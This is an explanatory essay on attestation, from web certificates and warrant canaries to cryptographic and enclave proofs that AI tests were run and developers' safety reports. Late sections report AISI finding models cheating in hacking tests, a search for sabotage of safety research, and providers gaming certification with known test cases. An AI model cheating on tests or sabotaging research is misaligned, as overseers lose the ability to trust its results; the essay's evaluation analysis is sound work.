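Every secure site has two matching keys, a public one that appears in its certificate and a private one that the operator keeps secret. The operator applies for the certificate to an issuer, which the industry calls a certificate authority (CA). The issuer tests whether the applicant controls the domain, for instance by asking for a random code to appear on the site, and then signs the certificate. When someone visits, the browser checks several things:

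1. The server must hold the private key, which it proves by signing part of the exchange that sets up the connection.
2. The certificate must cover the domain in the address bar, and today's date must fall within its period of validity.
3. The signatures must lead back to an issuer the browser trusts. As Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, explains, an intermediate certificate usually signs the site's certificate, and a root certificate that ships with the browser signs the intermediate.
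4. The issuer must not have revoked (withdrawn) the certificate, as far as the browser can tell.

Any trusted issuer can issue a certificate for almost any domain, so a bank that chooses its own issuer carefully can still be impersonated with a certificate from a careless one.

### The DigiNotar breach

In July 2011, an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer that browsers trusted worldwide, to create at least 531 false certificates. They covered 53 names, including Google, Facebook, the CIA and several rival issuers. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs the break-in for the Dutch government.

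The intruder made the first false certificate on 10 July. Nine days later, DigiNotar's staff repaired a routine test that checked issued certificates against the company's records, and it showed a mismatch. They revoked the false certificates they could find and by the end of the month believed they had contained the incident. But they had missed one that was valid for all of Google's sites. From 4 August, somebody used it on a large scale to intercept traffic between Google and users in Iran.

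The public found out about the fraudulent certificate only because Chrome ran an extra check, known as pinning, on Google's own sites. On 28 August, a Gmail user in Iran posted Chrome's warning on a Google support forum. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day, 50 days after the intruder had created it. Within a week the Dutch government and most browser makers had stopped trusting the company, and a court declared it bankrupt on 20 September.

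Nobody could list all the false certificates because DigiNotar kept its logs on servers that the intruder controlled. Investigators found signs of tampering, so false certificates could have been issued even where the logs contained no suspicious entries. The only safe course was to distrust every certificate from the affected systems, including those of honest customers.

### Revocation checks that fail open

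Browsers in 2011 could check for revocations by downloading a list of revoked certificates or by querying the issuer's server about a single certificate through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). During the Iranian attack, DigiNotar's server returned "good" for the false Google certificate in response to 654,313 queries from 298,140 different internet addresses.

The server had no record of that certificate, but the standard of the time allowed it to answer "good" about an unknown serial number. On 1 September, on the investigators' advice, DigiNotar set its server to treat every unknown certificate as revoked. This changed the check from one that fails open, counting missing information as a pass, to one that fails closed, counting it as a failure. In August 2012, the CA/Browser Forum, where issuers and browser makers agree on common rules, adopted a ballot on how servers should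 answer about certificates nobody had issued, according to the revision history in its *Latest Baseline Requirements* (2026).

Browsers also failed open, treating a certificate as fine if the issuer's server did not reply. ImperialViolet (2014) calls this policy "soft-fail". In ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), Adam Langley, a Google engineer, explained why browser makers had accepted it. Hotel and airport Wi-Fi often blocks everything except a secure sign-in page until the user signs in, so a browser that required a reply from the issuer could never load that page. An outage of an issuer's server would also take down its customers' sites.

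However, an attacker who can intercept someone's connection to a website can usually block the revocation check as well. Langley compared soft-fail checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash", because they work nearly all the time but fail during an attack. Even a successful check took a median of about 300 milliseconds and let the issuer see which sites people were visiting.

Kirk Hall, who had worked for an issuer, disputed this on the Forum's mailing list in 2017. He argued that if browsers got a timely answer to 90% of their queries, they could warn users about revoked certificates in those cases, which would greatly improve security. Markham (2017), in *Certificate lifetimes*, replied for Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, by quoting the seat-belt line.

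The disagreement is about which connections to count. Suppose browsers make 1,000 connections to sites with revoked certificates, and an attacker controls ten of them. If 90% of the ordinary checks get an answer, users see 891 warnings, but the ten people under attack see none. The 90% detection rate leaves out the attacked connections, which are the ones the checks most need to catch.

Hall's argument is stronger when the attacker can't block the check. Someone running a fraudulent website may have no control over the visitor's network, so a query about the site's revoked certificate would get through. Langley conceded that online checks can also work against an attacker close to the real site's server, but thought such an attacker could get new certificates from other issuers.

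Chrome instead pushed a list of important revocations to every browser in advance, so an attacker would have to block updates continuously from the moment of revocation, rather than just during the attack. Hall and a colleague, Chris Bailey, had first proposed the idea to the Forum in 2011. The list's weakness was its limited coverage. Google had hoped that issuers would keep it short by separating revocations that mattered for security from routine ones, but ImperialViolet reported in 2014 that this mostly hadn't happened. In the mailing-list thread *State of SSL-brokenness*, a critic also asked how open-source browsers without Google's resources could compile such lists. The reply was that no effective scheme existed, so anything would be an improvement.

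Pushed lists have since worked in an emergency. On 17 October 2026, a researcher told Google that eMudhra, an Indian issuer, had generated the private keys of eight intermediate certificates with too little randomness. Markovic (2026), in *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone*, reported that anyone could recover a key in under a second and then forge a certificate for any website. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) describes how Chrome blocked the eight keys through its pushed list without requiring users to restart their browsers. Firefox now goes further and receives a compressed record of nearly all revocations. Online queries are being phased out, and GÉANT, the European research network, stopped including OCSP addresses in its certificates in March 2026.

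### How public logs work

Revocation can begin only once somebody knows that a certificate is false. In July 2011, Google had no way to see that DigiNotar's systems had produced a certificate in its name. Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers developed after the breach, makes issuers publish their certificates in logs that anyone can search:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the issuer sends a draft, called a pre-certificate, to several logs with different operators.
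2. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp, which is a promise to add the entry, normally within 24 hours.
3. The issuer includes the timestamps in the finished certificate.
4. The browser rejects the certificate unless it has enough timestamps from logs the browser recognises, usually two or three.
5. Programs called monitors read every new entry and alert domain owners to certificates they did not request.

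DigiNotar's private logs were useless because the intruder could rewrite them. Public logs make rewriting detectable by storing their entries in a hash tree (also called a Merkle tree). The log turns each certificate into a short fingerprint with a hash function, then combines the fingerprints in pairs until only one, the root, is left.

A toy version shows the principle. Let fingerprints be numbers from 0 to 99. To combine two, multiply the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, add the results, and keep the last two digits. A log that contains certificates A, B, C and D, with the fingerprints 17, 42, 58 and 93, then has this tree:

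| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Combine A and B | 3 × 17 + 7 × 42 = 345 | 45 |
| Combine C and D | 3 × 58 + 7 × 93 = 825 | 25 |
| Combine the two results to get the root | 3 × 45 + 7 × 25 = 310 | 10 |

The log signs the root, 10, and publishes it. To prove that C is in the log, it supplies only 93 and 45. Anyone who has C can compute 58 from it, combine 58 with 93 to get 25, then combine 45 with 25 to get 10, which matches the root. This inclusion proof needs only one more number each time the log doubles in size, so a log with a billion certificates needs about 30.

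Suppose the log adds certificates E and F, with fingerprints 8 and 71. These combine to 21, and the new root is 77, the last two digits of 3 × 10 + 7 × 21 = 177. To show that it has only added entries, the log supplies 21 as a consistency proof. Anyone who kept the old root, 10, can combine it with 21 and check that the result is 77. If the log had secretly replaced C with a certificate whose fingerprint is 60, its first four entries would combine to 52 and the new root would be 3. Combining the old root with 21 would still give 77, so the proof would fail.

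The toy rule is easy to cheat. A dishonest log could supply 39 instead of 21, since 3 × 10 + 7 × 39 = 303. Real logs use a hash function called SHA-256, whose fingerprints are 256 bits long, and nobody knows a practical way to find a number that would make a false proof work. (Developers can use the same structure to commit to logs of AI test results.)

A log's cryptographic proofs leave two gaps. First, a log could show one tree to the public and another to a victim, each consistent with itself, so monitors have to compare the roots they receive. Second, a browser normally accepts the log's timestamp, which is only a promise to include the certificate, without asking for an inclusion proof. A log that colluded with an issuer could break that promise, which is one reason to require timestamps from more than one log. A newer design, Merkle Tree Certificates, builds the inclusion proof into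 the certificate. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) says that Chrome will support it and that Google is working with issuers to make such certificates available very early in 2027.

### What people found in the logs

Logs accept certificates without checking whether the applicant owns the domain, so DigiNotar's intruder could have logged the false certificates and obtained timestamps. But Google could then have seen the entry for its domain within about a day, instead of learning of the certificate seven weeks later from a user in Iran.

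*Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reports that Google did discover a later case through the logs. On 14 September 2015, Thawte, a brand of the large American issuer Symantec, issued a pre-certificate for google.com that Google had neither requested nor authorised. Chrome had required logging since January 2015 for "extended validation" certificates, a premium type.

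Symantec investigated and admitted issuing 23 unauthorised test certificates covering five organisations. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google then found several more in a few minutes, using only the logs. Symantec looked again and found another 164 certificates for 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Google responded by requiring Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016.

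That requirement helped outsiders look for further problems. In January 2017, the independent researcher Andrew Ayer searched the logs for certificates with "test" or "example" in their details and found about 270 suspicious ones from several issuers. The search resembled the comparison of Delve's reports, but it needed no leak because the logs were public. Symantec traced 127 of the certificates to CrossCert, a partner company that checked applications on its behalf. A wider investigation of Symantec's practices followed, and browser makers agreed to phase out trust in its certificates. According to Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, Firefox was to start rejecting certificates issued before June 2016 in May 2018, and the rest later. Symantec had by then sold the business to a competitor, DigiCert.

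Log timestamps are also useful when browsers withdraw trust from an issuer. A dishonest issuer can backdate a certificate to make it look older than a cut-off, but it can't backdate the log timestamps without the log operators' help. Chrome relied on these timestamps when it decided to drop eMudhra's remaining root. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* announced that Chrome would continue to accept certificates whose earliest timestamp was no later than 16 November 2026. The notice gave as a reason that eMudhra had not convincingly shown that its other keys were safe.

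The logs help only if someone checks them, however. In September 2025, it emerged that Fina, a Croatian issuer, had created unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public service run by the internet company Cloudflare. The certificates had been in the public logs for months, but Cloudflare had not set up its own monitoring service to raise alerts about this address. Hurst points out on the blog Unmitigated Risk that once such a certificate exists, nobody can tell what its holder has done with it, and that a short lifetime would have cut the exposure from months to days.

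### Certificates that soon expire

A certificate expires even if nobody finds the fault, reports it or tells the browser. The browser compares the certificate's end date with its own clock, so an attacker can't block the check by cutting the connection to the issuer. The certificate fails unless someone renews it, much as Johnston's anti-evidence seals lose their proof.

In April 2025, the CA/Browser Forum voted to shorten the maximum lifetime of certificates in steps. *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 issuers in favour, none against and five abstentions, and all four browser makers that voted supported it. The ballot's main argument is that a certificate describes the facts on the day of issue, and those facts are more likely to have changed the longer the certificate lasts. It calls validity periods "incredibly reliable" compared with revocation, which requires several parties to act and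 often comes late.

The first step took effect in March 2026. The last column below assumes that a claim is equally likely to become false on any day of the certificate's life.

| Certificates issued | Maximum lifetime | Average time a false certificate has left |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
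| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | about 24 days |

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates, is shortening certificate lifetimes faster than the rules require. Its standard lifetime will fall from 90 days to 64 in February 2027 and to 45 in 2028, according to *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026). Sites can already choose six-day certificates.

The DigiNotar case illustrates how much shorter lifetimes would help. The false Google certificate was valid for two years. Under a 47-day limit, it would have expired on 26 August 2011, three days before DigiNotar revoked it and after three weeks of mass interception. A six-day certificate would have expired before the interception began. But the intruder was still creating certificates on 20 July and could have given some of them later start dates.

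Renewal is a new test only if the issuer checks the facts again. TRUSTe skipped some of its yearly reviews of privacy seals, so renewal meant little in those years. Certificate issuers may likewise reuse an old check that an applicant controls a domain, so the ballot also cuts the maximum age of such a check from 398 days to 10. Let's Encrypt plans to cut it to seven hours in 2028. A thief who has copied a site's private key can also keep using it after renewal if the operator keeps the same key in the new certificate.

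Short lifetimes make it easier to withdraw trust from a whole class of certificates. From 15 March 2027, Chrome plans to reject certificates from issuers that use a common type of key called P-256. Hurst found that about one in four unexpired certificates came from such issuers, but nearly all of these certificates will expire before the deadline. Most site owners will get a replacement at an ordinary renewal without noticing.

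Expiry also makes honest sites fail when their operators forget to renew. Automation prevents most of these false alarms, but not every operator has it. TWCA, a Taiwanese issuer that abstained, feared that some sites would give up on certificates and go back to unencrypted connections, according to AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*. Browsers show a fairly discreet label for an unencrypted site but an alarming warning for an expired certificate, so a struggling operator could look safer with no certificate. Expiry therefore works only if having no attestation looks at least as bad as having a lapsed one.

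### Warrant canaries

Some internet companies have tried to use a lapsed statement to convey what they are legally forbidden to say. In the United States, the FBI can demand customer records with a national security letter, which usually comes with an order to keep it secret. A warrant canary is a public statement that a company has received no such demand. The company removes the statement, or stops renewing it, once it would be false. The legal theory is that the government can forbid a company to disclose a demand but probably can't force it to publish a lie, though the courts have hardly tested this.

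The discussion site Reddit included a canary in its January 2015 transparency report, stating that it had never received a national security letter, an order under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act or any other classified request for user information. The next report, published on 31 March 2016, omitted the statement. When users asked about it, chief executive Steve Huffman replied that he had been advised not to say anything one way or the other.

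Reddit may have dropped the statement because it had received a secret order, as many readers concluded, or it may have received nothing and dropped it because its lawyers had become nervous about canaries. Huffman's answer fits both explanations. If there was an order, users could not tell whether it concerned one account or thousands. They also could not narrow its date to a period shorter than 14 months, because the canary appeared only in a yearly report.

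A missing canary is weaker evidence of a secret order if canaries often disappear for innocent reasons. Suppose that 5% of companies receive a secret order in a given year and 90% of those remove their canary, while 10% of companies without an order lose theirs through forgetfulness, a redesign or a change of legal advice. Out of 1,000 companies, 45 canaries would disappear because of an order and 95 for other reasons. A missing canary would then raise the chance that a company had received an order from 5% to 32%, but most disappearances would still be false alarms.

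In early 2015, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and several partners launched Canary Watch, a website that tracked companies' warrant canaries and reported changes. The list grew to nearly 70 before the EFF ended the project in May 2016. Companies worded and published their canaries in so many different ways that software could not reliably monitor them. Some canaries vanished and came back, some were late, and others disappeared along with the company's whole website. Secrecy orders prevented anyone from confirming which of these changes were real warnings, so Canary Watch could not measure its rate of false alarms.

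A standard format with a fixed renewal date would have solved the monitoring problem for canaries, as it does for certificates, but readers still wouldn't have known what to do when a canary disappeared. When a certificate expires, the browser blocks the site, and the operator can fix this by renewing the certificate. After Reddit's canary disappeared, users had no agreed response, and a company under a secrecy order can't explain why its canary is gone.

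Riseup, an email provider for activists, failed to renew its canary in late 2016, and its users spent months wondering whether the government was spying on political movements. In February 2017, Riseup disclosed that it had complied with two sealed FBI warrants, one concerning an extortion ring and the other ransomware. The canary had correctly signalled a secret demand, but it covered so many kinds of demand that users could not tell an ordinary criminal investigation from mass surveillance. Riseup replaced it with a narrower statement, so a future lapse would be easier to interpret, but fewer kinds of demand would cause one.

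## Cryptographic and hardware proof that an AI test was run

When a developer reports that an AI model passed a safety test, readers can't check the report the way a browser checks a website's certificate. Developers usually keep a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) secret, so outsiders can't repeat the test. The developer could have made up the score, tested a different model, or now be serving its customers a cheaper one, and outsiders couldn't tell.

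A developer can prove that an AI test was run without revealing the model's weights in two ways. A secure chip can run the test and sign a record of what it ran, or the developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to show mathematically that the hidden model produced the score. Both methods can establish which test ran, on which model and with what result, but neither can show that the test measures safety. Showing that users are getting the tested model takes a new proof each time the model answers.

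### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a walled-off part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner is not supposed to read or change. When the enclave starts, the processor computes a hash, or fingerprint, of the software inside and signs the fingerprint with a key that nobody can extract. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists three checks for anyone who relies on the signed report. The signature must trace back to the chip's manufacturer, the fingerprint must match software they trust, and the report must include a fresh random number they supplied, so that nobody can reuse an old report.

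Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used enclaves to test a language model when the developer won't share the model and the auditor won't share the questions:

1. The enclave starts from a public software image, creates an encryption key, and publishes a signed report that covers both.
2. The developer and the auditor check the report. The developer then sends in the model, and the auditor the test code and questions, encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
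3. The enclave runs the test and produces a single overall score.
4. The hardware signs the score together with fingerprints of the model, the code and the questions. This record goes into a public log, much like those for web certificates.
5. When a user later asks the model something, an enclave loads the model and stops if its fingerprint differs from the one in the log. Otherwise it returns the answer with a signed record that links it to the model and the test score.

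A developer who swaps in another model can't produce the record in step 5. The user sees this failure only if their software rejects answers that lack the record.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (weights), on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It was slow because it used ordinary processors instead of graphics chips (GPUs). It produced 1.84 tokens, or word fragments, per second, compared with 202 on a GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without one, and $0.12 on the GPU. The enclave was therefore about 48 times as expensive as the GPU. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the processors without the enclave.)

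To fit the model into memory, the researchers also had to compress it by rounding its weights. The compressed model got 51.4% of general-knowledge questions right in the enclave, and the uncompressed one got 58.9% on the GPU. The researchers attribute the gap to precision and to the length of text the model could handle. Their design lets a developer deploy the full model based on a test of the compressed one, with a signed record that the compressed model was made from the full one. That record does not prove that the two behave alike.

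Newer hardware has removed most of the slowdown caused by confidential computing. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran a 229-billion-parameter model on up to eight GPUs and found that the protection slowed it by about 1.5% to 3%. Poorly configured software could raise the slowdown to 30% or 40%. They did not test whether the protection works.

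Readers must trust the manufacturer for that, which was Amazon in Schnabl and colleagues' prototype. Researchers have broken enclaves from several manufacturers. Schnabl and colleagues rely on memory encryption to stop attackers with physical access. But noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* quotes NVIDIA's white paper on an earlier GPU, the H100, which excludes "Sophisticated Physical attacks" from the GPU's guarantee. This exclusion matters if the developer under test owns the machine. Running the test on several manufacturers' hardware would let readers choose whom to trust, but a single broken enclave could then leak the model or the questions.

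### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a reader check that a calculation on secret numbers gave a stated result, without repeating the calculation or learning anything else about those numbers. The developer turns the steps of the calculation into equations between polynomials, and the reader's software checks these at a random point. If a step is wrong, the two sides of its equation are different polynomials, which can be equal at only a few points. For example, 3 + *x* + 5*x*² and 3 + *x* + 4*x*² are equal only when *x* is 0. If the software picks *x* at random from about 10⁷⁶ numbers, it will almost certainly expose the error.

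South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied such proofs to model tests. (A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check without contacting the prover.) Their system works like this:

1. The developer converts the model into a fixed list of arithmetic steps and derives two keys from it, one for making proofs and one for checking them.
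2. The developer runs the model on a public set of test questions in the ordinary way.
3. For each result, the developer makes a proof that includes the model's output and a fingerprint of the weights.
4. The developer publishes all the proofs, or combines them into one proof of the overall score.
5. A user who later doubts an answer can challenge the developer to prove that a model with the same fingerprint produced it.

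Publishing every test answer lets readers look for faults that don't show up in an average, such as a face-recognition system working better on white and male faces. It also lets competitors use the answers to train a copy, so a developer may prefer to publish only the score.

Challenges work like the random rechecks of Gujarat's pollution auditors. If a developer used a cheaper model for 5% of its answers, 100 random challenges would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one of those answers. If it did so for 1%, the chance would be 63%. A developer who refuses a challenge also fails visibly. However, somebody has to pay for the challenges.

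Cryptographic proofs that an AI test was run were slow to generate in 2024. The largest language model South and colleagues tested had only 250,000 parameters, and generating a proof for a single token took about 46 minutes. At that rate, a test with 1,000 one-token answers would take about a month on one machine, although several machines could share the work. Checking a proof took under three seconds.

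Later systems are much faster. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports 131 seconds for a 512-token text and a 13-billion-parameter model, but this is the sum of separate timings for parts of the calculation, run on made-up numbers, rather than the time for a complete proof of a real test. *Sable* (2026) reports a rate that works out at roughly 15 to 24 seconds per 1,000 tokens for a 32-billion-parameter model, but its proofs don't hide the weights. According to *Sable*, another system, FlashProve, does hide the weights and is about as fast per active parameter on a much larger model that uses only some of its parameters for each token.

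| Method | Source | Parameters | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, ordinary processors | Schnabl and colleagues | 8 billion, compressed | 1.84 tokens per second |
| Enclave, GPUs | Asad and Grunseid | 229 billion | About 1.5% to 3% slower than without protection |
| Zero-knowledge proof | South and colleagues | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds per token |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Liang and colleagues | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens |
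| Proof that doesn't hide the weights | *Sable* | 32 billion | About 15 to 24 seconds per 1,000 tokens |

Even so, *zkComposer* (2026), from the chip maker AMD, describes making a proof as substantially more computationally demanding than running the model. Enclaves on GPUs need less computation than zero-knowledge proofs but, unlike the proofs, require readers to trust a hardware manufacturer.

### From the tested model to the one in use

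How much a genuine proof tells the reader depends on what the record covers:

| Claim | What it takes to prove it |
|---|---|
| This test ran | The record must cover the questions and any test code, not just the model |
| It ran on this model | The record must include a fingerprint of the model that the reader can compare with other records |
| The model got this score | The scoring must take place inside the enclave or the proof, or readers must be able to redo it from the published answers |
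| Users get the same model | Each answer, or a random sample of them, needs its own proof, and somebody must check it |
| The model is safe | Neither method can prove this |

A proof that a test was run can easily fail to show which model was tested. The design for *ZK-SR117* (2026), a system for showing bank examiners that a lending model treats groups fairly, included a separate commitment to the bank's weights, which is a sealed fingerprint that the bank can't later match to different weights. But the system as built proves only that "some weights" produced the fairness statistic, and the examiner can't independently compare them with the weights the bank discloses. A bank could presumably test a fairer model than the one it uses to decide on loans.

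*FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial AI services, fixes the hidden weights once, when the developer publishes the model and before anyone asks for a proof. This takes about 32 bytes of storage per parameter, or roughly 13 terabytes for a 400-billion-parameter model.

A fingerprint of a model's weights changes if even one weight changes, so a test result lapses automatically when the developer updates the model. This visible failure is useful, but it also makes the developer repeat the test after harmless updates. The developer can still alter the model's behaviour without changing the fingerprint, by rewriting its standing instructions or connecting it to new tools, and the test result would not lapse. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing zero-knowledge systems cover only the language model's own calculation. If an AI agent looks something up through its provider,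 the provider could feed it a false result and the proof would still be valid.

A proof that one test took place doesn't reveal how many other tests the developer ran and didn't report. The developer can run a test ten times and publish only the best result, with a genuine proof, unless the rules require a public log entry before each run begins.

### Passing a test with known questions

Even if the proof is sound, the score is genuine, and the company uses exactly the model it tested, the model may behave quite differently on other questions of the same kind.

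Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, trained models that got over 99% of an auditor's test cases right but less than 30% of fresh cases drawn from the same source. An earlier version of the work, *Data Forging Attacks on Cryptographic Model Certification*, reported the same gap in 2025. In the researchers' example, an insurer that wants to deny claims could pass an accuracy audit and then wrongly reject large numbers of customers, without breaking any of the cryptography.

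The assumption that the test cases are independent of the model fails if the provider knows them in advance, because the provider can then prepare the model for them. Proving that the training followed the agreed procedure doesn't prevent this, because the provider chose the training data. Standard statistical comparisons of the training and test data didn't reveal the manipulation either.

Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and judged six at least partly vulnerable. For three of the six, the papers left out important details but suggested using public test data, which would make the schemes vulnerable. Most of the experiments used decision trees, which sort cases by asking a series of simple questions, and the trials on neural networks were preliminary. The 30% figure is therefore not an estimate for large language models, but the logical gap is the same for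 any model.

The proposed repair changes the order of events so that the auditor draws fresh test cases only after the provider has committed to a model. The provider then proves the model's score on those cases. This order gives the false-pass rate an upper limit that anyone can calculate.

Suppose the auditor wants to pass models that are wrong at most 5% of the time and allows a margin of two percentage points for luck, so a model passes if it gets no more than 7% of the test cases wrong. With *n* cases and a margin of *δ*, a model whose true error rate is above 9% passes with a probability of at most

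2e^(−2*nδ*²)

For 10,000 cases and a margin of 0.02, this limit is 2e⁻⁸, or about 0.07%. The same limit applies to the chance that a model with an error rate of 5% or less fails. A pass is therefore at least 1,500 times more likely for a model with an error rate of 5% or less than for one above 9%, but it is weak evidence about models in between. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

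Few attestations have such a high likelihood ratio, and it depends on using test cases the provider hasn't seen. If the provider knew the cases beforehand, the false-pass rate could be close to 100%, even with the same cryptography. The auditor needs new cases for every audit, which can be expensive. South and colleagues and Schnabl and colleagues used public datasets in their demonstrations, though the enclave design can also keep an auditor's questions secret.

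Liang and colleagues' system follows the repaired order. They calculate that a developer has roughly a 1 in 10³⁸ chance of getting a false score past the checks. That figure covers only the arithmetic, and they warn readers not to treat their certificate as a broader guarantee of safety. *ZK-SR117* partly follows that order, since the examiner's random number determines which rows of data the test uses. But the bank supplies the rows, so random selection can't make up for cases the bank left out.

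Testing on fresh cases also measures only average behaviour on the kind of data the auditor samples, but someone trying to misuse a model looks for the rare inputs on which it fails.

### Robustness certificates

Another kind of certificate, the robustness certificate, covers deliberately chosen inputs. Attackers can fool an image classifier by changing a picture so slightly that people don't notice. A robustness certificate gives a radius around an input within which no change can alter the classifier's answer.

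In a common method, randomised smoothing, the software adds random noise to many copies of the picture, classifies each one, and takes the most frequent answer. If *σ* is the strength of the noise, *p*₁ a cautious low estimate of the top answer's share and *p*₂ a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's, the radius is

*r* = (*σ*/2) × [Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)]

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. With noise of 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64. The more clearly the top answer wins, the larger the radius. The guarantee holds with high probability, since the shares are estimates from a sample.

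Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people easily read too much into this guarantee. The radius shows how far the input is from one that would get a different answer, but the answer it gets now may be wrong. If an attacker has already altered a picture of a stop sign so that a car reads it as a speed limit, the altered picture can also have a certificate, which then guarantees that further small changes won't correct the mistake. A classifier that gave the same answer to every picture would get a certificate every time.

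Cullen and colleagues therefore think these certificates may currently provide more security theatre than security. Altered pictures may tend to get smaller radii, but no theory guarantees this, and the usual certificates don't cover changes such as rotating the picture. In their view, users can reliably act only on the absence of a certificate, so here too a failure is more informative than a pass.

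### Assertions that block a release

Developers can also make their release software check test results automatically. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes recording each safety result in a standard machine-readable format. The record names and describes the property and gives the metric, the value, the test conditions, and the evidence, including a fingerprint of the model. One example records an image classifier's accuracy of 0.85 under a specified attack.

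Before a release, the software compares these records with a policy. For a chatbot that looks up documents, the policy might require certified source data and scores above 0.90 for finding the right documents and 0.95 for resisting jailbreaks. If any requirement isn't met, the software blocks the release, so nobody has to notice a warning in an appendix. Because each record is tied to a fingerprint, an old result can't pass for a test of the new model.

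People still choose the metrics, the thresholds, and the rules for combining results. If the jailbreak score is the share of attempts the chatbot resists, a threshold of 0.95 allows almost one attempt in 20 to succeed. Whether that is acceptable, and whether the attempts resemble real attacks, are questions the software can't answer. (The same doubt applies to the tests in developers' own safety reports.)

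The combining rules can also be wrong. Zhao suggests that if two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote in one system, a conservative rule would give the system the lower score, 0.6. But if each score is the share of attacked pictures that the model classifies correctly, the two models may both be right on only 40% of the pictures. A system that requires them to agree could then score 0.4, and the software would still release it under a policy that requires 0.5, because the rule gives it 0.6.

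It also matters whose software does the checking. A browser checks a certificate for the person relying on it, whereas the developer runs the release check. Outsiders don't see when a release is blocked, and a developer who controls the policy can lower a threshold when a model fails. Customers would not have to rely on the developer's check if their own software rejected answers without a valid test record, as Schnabl and colleagues' design allows.

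## AI developers' reports that a model is safe to release

Release software can enforce a threshold, but customers usually learn how the tests went from a document that the developer writes. A system card is published with a new AI model and describes the model's abilities, its behaviour in safety tests and the safeguards around it. A risk report goes further and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. In both, the developer vouches for its own product. A developer that shelves a model after bad results has no release to document, so the worst failures may never appear in a report.

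For each danger, these reports usually make one of three claims:

| Claim | Example | What would show that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability | It can't help an amateur make a biological weapon | One amateur gets that help from it |
| The ability is below a threshold | It helps a little, but not enough to add serious risk | Someone finds a way of using the model that takes it over the threshold |
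| Safeguards cover the ability | It could help, but filters and monitoring stop people from using it that way | Someone gets round the filters or steals the model |

The claim about safeguards is partly about the company. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example of such a "control argument", in which the developer claims that the system could cause serious harm but is restricted, that nobody will modify it to lift the restriction, and that nobody will steal its weights. Testing the model can't show whether someone could steal the weights.

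Thresholds are difficult to set because developers can't safely test the danger itself. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) gives an example. Developers can't let amateurs try to build a biological weapon with a model's help, but they can test whether the model helps amateurs pass a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen. A low score on this proxy is reassuring only if a model that could help build the weapon would have led to a higher score.

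### One success against a thousand failures

If a tester gets a model to find a certain kind of security hole, the model can do at least that much. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes such a result as a lower bound on the model's abilities. A failed attempt is weaker evidence, because the model may lack the ability or the tester may have used a poor prompt or the wrong tools.

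Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that every model it checked for cheating in its hacking tests tried to cheat, which meant taking a shortcut that the rules banned or that lay outside the task. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus, over 475 runs each. One run in which a model cheated would have been enough to prove that it sometimes cheats.

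AISI researchers also looked for sabotage of safety research by four leading models working as coding assistants. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) report "no confirmed instances" in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. This describes only what the search turned up and leaves open whether the models would ever do it. The caution is justified, because an international group of researchers judged current tests "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour" in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), repeating the wording of the 2025 edition.

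### What zero successes can prove

A run of failures does put a limit on how often a model succeeds. Suppose it succeeds at a dangerous task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails all *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that brings this chance down to 5%, because any higher success rate would make a clean run even less likely:

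(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

| Attempts, all failures | Exact 95% upper limit | 3/*n* | Successes at that limit in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | about 259,000 |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | about 29,500 |
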